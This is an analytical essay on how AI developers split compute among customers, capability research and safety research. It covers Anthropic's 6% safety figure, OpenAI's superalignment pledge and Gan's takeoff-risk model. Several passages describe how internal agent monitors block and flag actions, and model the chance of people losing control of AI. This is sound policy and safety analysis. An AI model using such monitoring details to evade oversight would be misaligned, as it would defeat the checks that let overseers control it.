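Anthropic relies on selling its models, so its research budget depends heavily on customer demand. A developer within a larger business can pay for research from advertising or cloud profits. It can give its agents more chips for several years without first finding customers for its models, provided its shareholders accept this. This is presumably what Kantrowitz means by calling the projects at Google and Meta insensitive to profit. Steadier income also makes borrowing easier. Google doesn't need a guarantor, and can act as one for the data centres that Anthropic uses.

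Thompson thinks Meta gives up the least by offering its AI model to consumers, because it has no cloud business or corporate software customers competing for the same chips, and it already earns advertising money from its users. Meta doesn't have to turn away businesses that pay by the token in order to answer consumers' free questions. But serving consumers still has an opportunity cost, contrary to Thompson's conclusion, because Meta also needs chips to recommend posts and choose advertisements, and it could rent them out, as SpaceXAI does.

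Free ChatGPT users occupy chips that OpenAI could use to run agents for businesses. Thompson long regarded ChatGPT's huge audience as an advantage, but for this reason he also counts it as a cost until advertising brings in enough money. He expects OpenAI to be strongly tempted to favour the businesses. Once advertising does pay, each free conversation will earn something, and taking that compute for research will mean giving up more revenue than it does now.

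Cloud companies have the most uses for their chips to choose between. Amazon must balance its shops, its cloud customers and its investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google has its consumer services, its cloud and its own stake in Anthropic. If either takes chips from its cloud for internal research, it may be taking them from a rival developer that it partly owns. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors that its three main cloud suppliers are also its competitors, shareholders and customers, and could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Google runs more research agents, for example, Anthropic could have fewer chips to divide between its own research and its customers. Anthropic's response is a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and manage data centres for it and it leases the chips for five years. That should make it less dependent on its rivals'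 decisions, but it will still owe the rent if its customers leave.

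## How much of the internal compute goes to safety

Between 13 and 20 July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research and development compute to safety. It published the measurement in September, alongside its figures on internal agents. The measurement excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller than 6%.

### What the 6% counts

Anthropic measured how its compute was divided using a classifier, software that assigns each computing job to a category. To check the result, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the figure and let someone rerun the classifier on a random sample of jobs, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary from the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR.

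The definitions matter because a lot of research improves both safety and capability. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic left this mixed work out of its safety total. It also left out the compute for safety classifiers, which are separate models that check for misuse. For both reasons, Anthropic calls 6% a conservative estimate.

An invented example from Dean and Larsen shows how much these two choices could change safety's reported share of research compute, even if the company uses its chips in exactly the same way. In their sample disclosure, capability research takes 64% of the company's compute, other research 4% and safeguard classifiers 4%. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If the "other research" is all safety work, safety's share is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, very close to Anthropic's figure. Counting the classifiers as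 safety research raises it to 11% (8 ÷ 72). If the company leaves out the classifiers but counts a tenth of its capability research as safety work because it serves both purposes, the share is 15%.

Dean and Larsen have good reason to count any job that helps capability at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety, because they want to limit capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to overcount. They consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI progress than to count some harmless work by mistake, because companies might relabel their projects to escape a limit. But this rule will undercount safety research, since a project that makes a model both more honest and more useful adds nothing to the safety share.

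One week is also a short sample. If a developer uses 100 units of compute for research, 6 of them for safety, and then starts a training run that needs another 40, the safety share falls from 6% to 4.3% even though the safety teams still use 6 units. A week between large training runs would make the share look unusually high, and we can't tell from Anthropic's figure which kind of week it covers.

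Anthropic describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is true of the amount a company uses, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), though readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

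Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to evade the rules. If they mean 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the whole safety category in their example, so an audit that accurate could expose a large hidden capability programme and still miss a doubling of safety research. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check whether the jobs match their labels.

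### The 12% figure

Anthropic gave a second figure for the same week, 12%, but reports differ on what it measures. IT之家 and PyTorchKR describe it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research.

The first reading is more likely because PyTorchKR's summary, the most detailed of the three, lists the 6% and the 12% together as measures of how much compute went to safety. EconoTimes' reading is also plausible, since it would put AI-driven research at roughly 9% of all Anthropic's compute, within the 2% to 15% estimated earlier for its internal agents.

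If the first reading is right, safety got 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, twice its 6% share of all research compute. AI-driven research then used at most about half of research compute, because 12% of any larger share would exceed the 6% that all safety work used. If AI-driven research used 30% of research compute, safety got only 3.4% of the rest. The rest may include the largest training runs, which would explain why safety's share of it was so low.

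### Safety's share of all compute

To turn the 6% into a share of all compute, we need to know how much of Anthropic's compute went to research and development. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research and development, safety got

0.06 × 0.73 ≈ 4.4% of all compute.

The true share could be lower, mainly because of free users. If they used a tenth of all compute, research had 63% and safety 3.8%. The share could also be higher. If paying customers used only 22% of the compute, as in the earlier illustration, and research used all the rest, safety got 4.7%. The reported 6% is also rounded, so it could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5%. A range of 3% to 5% covers most of these possibilities.

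The calculation also combines a share of spending over six months with a share of compute use in one week of the following quarter. A share of spending can differ from a share of compute use when some chips cost more than others.

In dollars, 4.4% of Anthropic's compute bill came to about $19 million a week at the second quarter's average rate and $33 million a week at the third quarter's. The July week fell near the start of the third quarter, when spending was rising quickly, so the true amount was probably somewhere in between. (Gan's model starts with 5% of all compute in safety research, which is an assumption but looks reasonable for Anthropic.)

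### Why safety research can lose the contest for compute

If Anthropic's teams compete for compute on expected return, as its finance chief, Rao, described, safety teams are at a disadvantage whenever return is measured in revenue. A better coding model brings in money, while a successful safety project may only prevent an accident.

An accident would also harm people outside the company, and the developer doesn't get paid for protecting them. Let Δp be the amount by which a safety project lowers the chance of an accident, D the developer's loss if the accident happens, and H the loss to everyone else. The project is worth Δp × D to the developer and Δp × (D + H) to society as a whole.

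Suppose a safety project needs $50 million of compute and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $3 billion in damages and lost sales, and other people $27 billion. The project is worth $30 million to the developer, so a developer that cared only about profit would turn it down. It is worth $300 million to society, six times its cost.

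This argument is weaker for the worst accidents, because they could destroy the developer too. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's listing, cutting the chance of losing the whole company by one percentage point would be worth $15 billion to its shareholders, far more than the $50 million of compute. A developer confident of that effect would pay for the project out of self-interest, even though it would still ignore most of the harm to others.

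But developers can rarely be confident of the effect. If safety research cut the annual chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, it would prevent an average of one accident per century. The developer has to judge the work by indirect evidence, such as tests of how often a model misbehaves, and two informed people could differ by a factor of ten on what a project is worth. If the $50 million project lowers the risk by somewhere between 0.2 and 2 percentage points, it is worth between $6 million and $60 million to the developer. A manager comparing that range with $55 million from customers who are already waiting will probably serve the customers.

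Competition makes the problem worse. A developer can keep a new training method secret and sell a better model than its rivals. Publishing a safety method helps rivals too, while keeping it secret leaves the developer exposed to accidents caused by their models. Gan cites research on why developers in AI races may neglect safety under these conditions.

Some safety research also improves the product. Stopping a coding agent from deleting files it shouldn't touch makes the agent safer and easier to sell, so a team can justify the work on commercial grounds. Under a strict rule on mixed work, it would count as capability research. The 6% therefore probably leaves out much of the safety work for which teams can most easily get compute, and the work it includes has the weakest commercial case.

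### When safety research needs less compute, or gets more

A low share may reflect what the research needs. IT之家 reports Anthropic's view that safety research usually takes less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute is a poor measure of the company's overall effort on safety. A team that studies a finished model may need many skilled people and few chips. The April safety project described earlier used about $18,000 of compute. Even at the second quarter's rate, a week of Anthropic's spending on safety compute would have paid for about a thousand such projects.

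Anthropic's safety teams used $19 million of compute in a week, so they evidently do some much larger work as well. The April project's method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which suggests that a cheap result on a small model may need an expensive test on a large one before anybody can rely on it.

It would be more useful to know what the safety teams would do with more compute. A 6% share could be plenty if their experiments start as soon as they are ready, but even 20% could be too little if good experiments wait for weeks. Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing how long safety jobs wait for chips, compared with capability jobs of the same size.

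A developer has much more reason to give compute to safety work when it can't train or release a model without that work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and introduced new safety monitoring. If each day of delay costs a developer $20 million, as in the earlier break-even example, safety work that shortens a pause by ten days is worth $200 million, so revenue alone can justify giving it compute that would otherwise serve customers.

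That incentive favours testing the next model and building its safeguards, because this work brings forward a release that managers already expect. Once a model is safe enough to release, making it even safer may add little to sales. The incentive also doesn't support research on problems that might appear only in much more capable models, unless the company or its regulators set a standard that depends on solving them.

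#### Agents and monitoring

Research agents could increase the amount of compute that safety teams can use. If the more likely reading of the 12% figure is correct, AI-driven work used twice as large a share of safety compute as of research compute overall. A safety team that once had too few people to test a model in thousands of situations can now have agents do it, and each test needs inference. But capability teams have the same agents, so safety's share of compute won't necessarily rise.

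Agents also need monitoring, which takes more compute as their number grows. A developer that doubles its agents has roughly twice as many actions to check, even if it does no more safety research. PyTorchKR reports that in August Anthropic's monitors covered all the agent activity in its measurement. One system checks actions before agents carry them out, and IT之家 says this system blocked about one action in 47,000 that month, or more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions. Another system reads what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

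OpenAI puts the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. If that means one extra unit of compute for every five units of monitored work, an agent that displaces $4 an hour of customer revenue displaces $4.80 with its monitor. The developer should include the monitor in the cost of the agent. Each new agent then comes with a monitor, so monitoring doesn't have to compete separately for compute.

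The compute used for monitoring is a poor proxy for the share of internal compute that goes to safety. A company that runs ten times as many agents may use ten times as much compute to watch them while using less for research into why they misbehave.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023, three years before Anthropic published its measurement, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to safety research over the next four years. The compute was for a new "superalignment" team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team was set up to work out how people could keep AI systems much smarter than themselves acting as intended.

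Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. These accounts came from insiders, most of them unnamed, but Leike had led the team, and his public statement supports the claim that it was short of compute.

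The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because "secured to date" fixed the amount in 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then and promised the team 20 of them for four years. If its capacity then tripled each year, as its compute spending has, those 20 units would have been 6.7% of the total by mid-2024, 2.2% by mid-2025 and 0.7% by mid-2026. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the superalignment team could now have a smaller share of the company's compute than safety research has at Anthropic.

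The pledge can be read in other ways. If OpenAI had already ordered chips for later years, its "secured" compute could have been several times what it was using in 2023, and the pledge would have been larger by the same factor. If 20% was the total for all four years, the team would have averaged only 5 units a year. OpenAI published no schedule, so after ten months outsiders could not tell whether it was behind or planned to deliver most of the compute later.

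In the same example, a pledge of 20% of all compute, updated as the company grew, would have reached 540 units by mid-2026, 27 times the fixed amount. That is one reason a developer might prefer to pledge a share of only the compute it already has. A fixed pledge gives the safety team a predictable amount of compute, but that amount soon becomes small compared with the compute used for the capability research the team is supposed to keep up with.

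The 20% overhead that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is the extra compute used for monitoring, and is unrelated to the 20% it pledged to safety research in 2023. Converting the overhead into a safety share would require knowing how much work OpenAI monitors, and the result would still leave out safety research.

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI don't separate safety research from capability research, so they don't provide a safety share either. Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures would make a comparison possible, because each company would report the share of its total compute that goes to non-capability research, perhaps every two weeks.

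## Whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety

A developer that wants to give safety research a larger share of its compute has to take that compute from customers or from capability research. Customers get less service immediately if the compute comes from them, whereas taking it from capability research delays better models. The delay also hurts customers, but it gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each model.

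Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, using the same economic model that produced the earlier estimate of how many days a given amount of compute gains. Gan imagines a regulator who tells the developer how to divide its compute so as to minimize the chance of catastrophe, within a limit on what customers lose. A developer deciding for itself would instead ask whether an hour of research is worth more than serving the customer it displaces.

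### How the model works

Gan's scenario divides all compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Total compute doubles every six months, so a constant share is a growing amount. The scenario covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task.

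The assumed shares of compute at full speed are 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, is 75%. Both figures come from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

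Research pace, the speed at which capability rises, is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, as in the earlier estimate. It also rises as the models doing the research improve, so by the end of the takeoff period the same compute gives ten times the research pace it gave at the start.

Gan measures the knowledge gained from safety research by how much it lowers the danger from a model of any given capability. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something by studying its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. At a 5% share, safety knowledge halves that danger about every eight months.

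Hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next month if none has happened yet. It rises with capability and falls with safety knowledge. Part of it builds up over time, because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. The rest comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. Slower research therefore adds months of exposure to dangerous models but doesn't increase the danger from training them. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39.

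The service budget is the most that customers may lose, as a percentage of the services they would have received during the takeoff period at full speed. Gan measures services with an index, the square root of customers' compute multiplied by model quality. On this measure, customers give up their least valuable uses first, so each further cut in compute hurts more. The regulator also may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, a limit that represents the risk that a rival catches up.

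### How long a research cut delays better models

If the developer cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 25%, the research slows to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its former speed, because its pace is proportional to the square root of compute.

Total compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. The research effort that a developer accumulates by month T is therefore proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. At full speed the takeoff period ends at month 18, when this comes to 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83. The slower developer has to accumulate the same amount:

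(1/√2) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83,

which gives T = 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Better research models drop out of the comparison because they speed up both developers equally at each level of capability. If compute weren't growing, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens it because the slower developer does its later work with more chips.

### Why the answer depends on what happens at the end

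Gan compares the two sources at a point where customers have already given up some compute, leaving 50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers. The regulator wants to move one more percentage point to safety.

If the percentage point of compute comes from customers, they lose some service during the takeoff period, but every model still arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, safety gets the same extra compute and also more time before each level of capability. The extra time reduces hazard more than the longer exposure to dangerous models increases it, so taking the compute from capability research cuts hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and frees its compute.

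How much is lost during that second wait depends on how much of the released compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95% and safety research keeps 5%. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the hardware suits only training, their share stays at 45%.

| Source of one more point for safety | Cut in total hazard (H) | Services lost, in index units | Hazard cut per unit lost |
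|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers should give up compute for safety if their share of compute after the takeoff period would be higher than 63.5%, and capability research should if that share would be lower. The loss is the same from either source when finishing the period would raise customers' services by 34%. Services grow with the square root of compute, so that increase requires 1.34² ≈ 1.8 times as much compute, which would raise customers' share from 35.2% to 63.5%.

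Customers were queuing for compute in 2026, but that is weak evidence that they would want all the compute they would get if their share jumped to 95%. Total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so they would have about 17 times as much as they had at the start. They might well want that much, because the models would be so much better.

### What customers can pay for

With a service budget of 11.5%, customers can give up 22% of their compute, which lowers their share of the total from 45% to 35.2%. Safety research almost triples its share, to 14.8%, but learns only 36% faster, because half of its learning doesn't depend on compute and the other half grows with the square root of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%, and no model is delayed. If the chance at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, it would fall to 16.3%.

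The regulator can do better on the same budget by moving the safety work earlier. In one of Gan's schedules, safety gets 25.8% of compute until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint, then 5% again. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52.1%, and a schedule with twelve stages lowers it to 51.0%. Moving the work earlier helps because knowledge gained early gives protection for the rest of the period, and because customers lose less when chips are fewer and models weaker.

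At this budget, timing matters more than where the compute comes from. Starting early cuts the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points compared with a constant share. Letting the regulator take compute from capability research as well cuts it by at most another 0.9 points. Gan's baseline favours starting early because it assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive whenever it is done. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time late in the takeoff, when models are more dangerous but can also help more with safety research.

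A larger safety programme strengthens the case for cutting capability research. If the regulator raised safety to 25% of compute by taking only from customers, customers would be left with 25% and lose about a quarter of their services. Once the safety budget passes 30.2% and customers are down to 22% of compute, taking the next percentage point from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use everything that research released.

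### Developers that already do a lot of research

The answer also reverses when capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Taking one percentage point of compute from research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months if research has 50% of compute, but by only 0.09 months if it has 65%, because the point is then 1.5% of research's share instead of 2%. Customers also start with only about 30% of compute in the 65% case, so losing a point is a bigger loss to them. The break-even level in that case is 97.4%, which is more than customers could ever receive, so capability research should always give up the compute. When research starts with less than 42% of compute, customers should give it up even if they could use none of what research later releases.

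These limits depend on how strongly research responds to compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.5. If the exponent were below 0.31, losing compute would slow research so little that research should always give up the compute. If it were above 0.85, customers should always give it up. The dispute over experiment compute is partly about this exponent, and the available evidence doesn't rule out either case.

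Gan applies the 64% limit to Anthropic. At least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than from customers, who already face limits. In 2025 the share was 62%, just below the 64% limit.

The margin above 64% is thin because the 73% includes free users, staff outside research and safety research itself. If safety takes 6% of research compute, as Anthropic measured in July, the capability share stays above 64% only if free users and non-research staff together use less than about 5% of all compute. If paying customers used 22% instead of 27%, that limit would be about 10%. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute either group uses. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%. If it were 59%, taking compute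 from customers would sacrifice less than taking it from capability research only if customers' share after completion exceeded a threshold somewhere between 63.5% and 97.4%.

Anthropic's accounts also cover a period before Gan's scenario begins. Members of the AI Futures Project put the median date for full automation of software engineering between 2027 and 2030. Anthropic's split moved by about 11 percentage points between 2025 and early 2026, so it could be quite different by then. Gan's conclusion about Anthropic may well be right, but supporting it would take a better measurement of the research share.

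### How much customers value extra compute

The square root in the service index is also an assumption, and changing it affects the result more than any other change Gan tries. Changing the exponent changes the implied price elasticity of demand. If services grow with compute to the power η and customers pay what the last hour of compute is worth to them, the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − η).

| Exponent (η) | Elasticity it implies | Customer share at which the sources break even |
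|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 240% |
| 0.5 (baseline) | 2 | 63.5% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 42.9% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 36.5% |

A level above 95% means capability research should always give up the compute. With a low exponent, customers gain little when research releases its compute at the end, so they lose little by waiting for it.

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 1.1, which implies an exponent of about 0.1 and a break-even level of roughly 60,000%. Even the top of their 95% range, 1.54, implies an exponent of only 0.35. On this evidence, taking compute from capability research looks like a smaller sacrifice than taking it from customers, whether or not Anthropic's research share exceeds 64%. But the estimate reflects only day-to-day changes, and an elasticity of 2 or more over several years would restore the baseline answer.

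Prices also understate what services are worth. If a hospital uses a model to treat patients better, they benefit by more than the hospital pays. Gan therefore treats the exponent as a choice about how to value services, and publishes the result for each choice without saying which is correct.

### The assumed risks

The AI Futures Project gave its 75% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. But the level of risk does not affect whether customers or capability research should give up compute. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed anywhere from 5% to 90%, the hazard from each source changes in the same proportion and the break-even level stays at 63.5%.

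The productivity of safety research matters much more. The AI Futures Project estimated that risk could fall to about 40% if the government set a limit on each company's risk and outside assessors estimated whether the company was below it. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and sets the productivity of safety research to match, which makes safety research quite effective. If it were a tenth as productive, the break-even level would fall to 38.2%, and customers should give up compute even if they could never use the released compute. Slowing capability research would then produce too little safety knowledge to make up for the longer exposure to dangerous models. If safety research produced no knowledge at all, moving compute to it from capability research would raise the risk.

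Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of losing control of AI. Gan lists this among the measurements needed to test the model's predictions. Until someone measures it, the estimate that risk falls from 75% to 57.7% rests mainly on the AI Futures Project's guesses and Gan's interpretation of them.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for instance because a very capable AI that is still under control helps to make its successors safe. If the danger continued, the break-even level would rise to at most 66.2%, but the risk itself would be much higher. In one version, the danger after takeoff starts at the level it had already reached and falls only as safety knowledge grows. The chance of catastrophe is then over 99%, even if customers give up 11.5% of their services.

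### Profits and rivals

The developer in Gan's model follows instructions, makes no profit and never runs short of money. Its stock of chips grows at the same rate whether customers or capability research give up the compute. For a real developer, taking compute from customers can reduce the revenue that pays for later chips. If it turned away customers who pay by use, a 22% cut in serving compute could cost it 22% of its revenue. If it raised its price instead, and the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, revenue would fall by only about 2%. So the rule that customers should give up compute is more practical for a developer willing to raise its prices.

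A developer that takes compute from research may lose its lead if its rivals don't slow down too. The 12-month limit allows for this only roughly, because it assumes a rival that never reacts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing developers, who go too fast both because each wants to win the commercial race and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. The commercial race accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk between competing developers and developers under a common rule when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when it carries a 25% chance.

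A regulator would therefore probably have to apply any cut in research to all the leading developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development. It also does not reserve compute for safety research or specify who should give it up. When Anthropic published its compute measurements, it noted that it would expect the numbers to change if developers coordinated on their pace. This suggests that competition partly explains the current division of compute.

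### Two proposals that spare customers

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Two proposals that followed would take compute from capability research and leave customers with more than they have now.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government require each leading company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves 5% for capability research, 45 percentage points less than in Gan's baseline. Customers would gain 25 of those points and safety research 20. By Gan's formula for research pace, the takeoff period would last 33 months instead of 18, a 15-month delay that exceeds the 12-month limit.

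This goes far beyond anything that Gan's 11.5% budget calls for. If customers couldn't use the released compute, the best constant division in that case would cut capability research only to 40.7%. The AI Futures Project wants to slow the takeoff period itself, and the minimum for customers lets companies earn money from the compute they can no longer use for research. They might not earn much more. If a company raised its customers' share from 27% to 70%, it would have 2.6 times as much to sell. With an elasticity of 1.1 it would have to cut its price by 58% to sell it all, and its revenue would rise by only 9%. (Customers already waiting at the current price would make this somewhat better.)

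Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group in November, propose a cap on capability research instead of the two minimums. In their example, capability research and the training that uses customer data fall from 66% of compute to 20%. Customers' share rises by 32 percentage points, and the shares for safeguard classifiers and non-capability research, which includes safety, rise by 7 points each. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the rapid acceleration they expect from automated research.

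The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, proposes moving compute only if a company's automated research crosses a risk threshold that experts set in advance. A threshold might be a certain speed of improvement, or an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. The compute would then move from the risky research to serving customers and building new applications, or to safety research and defences such as finding and patching software flaws. IFP doesn't specify what shares of compute should go where, and it doesn't argue that automation has reached the point where any should move.

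IFP's plan would let capability research keep its compute as long as it stays below the thresholds, whereas the AI Futures Project would take all of that compute away. IFP's plan would therefore give up less research if automated research turns out to be safe, but it depends on noticing the danger in time. It also doesn't specify how much of the compute taken from capability research would go to safety research. A company could give all of it to customers, which would slow the risky research but add to safety knowledge only through what the company learns from its models in use.

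Neither proposal requires customers to give up anything. Gan's baseline favours taking a small amount of compute for safety from customers if they could later use most of what research releases. The proposals fit the model better if safety needs a large share of compute, if research already has most of it, or if customers get little value from more compute.

### Safety work that makes models more capable

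The same experiment can serve both safety and capability research, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. All of these plans, however, assume that moving compute to safety research takes it away from capability research.

Gan tests the effect of safety work also advancing capability by counting each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. In the case where compute from customers raises safety's share to 14.8%, this adds about 4% to the effective compute for capability research. The takeoff period then ends about six days earlier, and the chance of catastrophe rises by less than one percentage point. If safety work advanced capability as much as capability research does, the takeoff period would end nearly four weeks earlier, and moving compute from capability research to safety would not slow capability at all.

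The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio, since it assumes that its 25% for safety would advance capability as much as another 5% of capability research. The effect is much larger in its plan because capability research gets only 5%, so the overlap doubles the effective amount. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period would last about 28 months instead of 33. What the safety teams work on therefore matters more when a regulator restricts capability research more tightly.

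The overlap also makes it harder to choose a division in advance. Gan tests constant divisions under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. With the 11.5% budget and no overlap, the best division chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice with full knowledge. With the overlap, the difference is as large as 5.9 points. The overlap brings better models sooner, which makes up for some of what customers lose, so a regulator who knew about it could allocate more compute to safety.

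A developer under a cap would have a strong incentive to choose safety projects that also improve its models. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used the safety share for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that also benefits its rivals. But it might also keep its newest models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability, and raising it once the rules work. Companies could ask outside auditors to let them withhold details, but not findings that advance capability.

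Westover and Sheffield note that a regulator could avoid having to define capability work by counting everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject this because the company could then use none of its remaining compute to improve safety. If their narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemption for safety work. Companies could then no longer avoid the cap by labeling capability research as safety work, but safety research would have to compete with capability research for the same capped compute.

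Publication may be the better remedy if it removes the motive to race. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. The AI Futures Project's rule covers only the safety share, so companies could still compete using what they learned from the remaining 5%.
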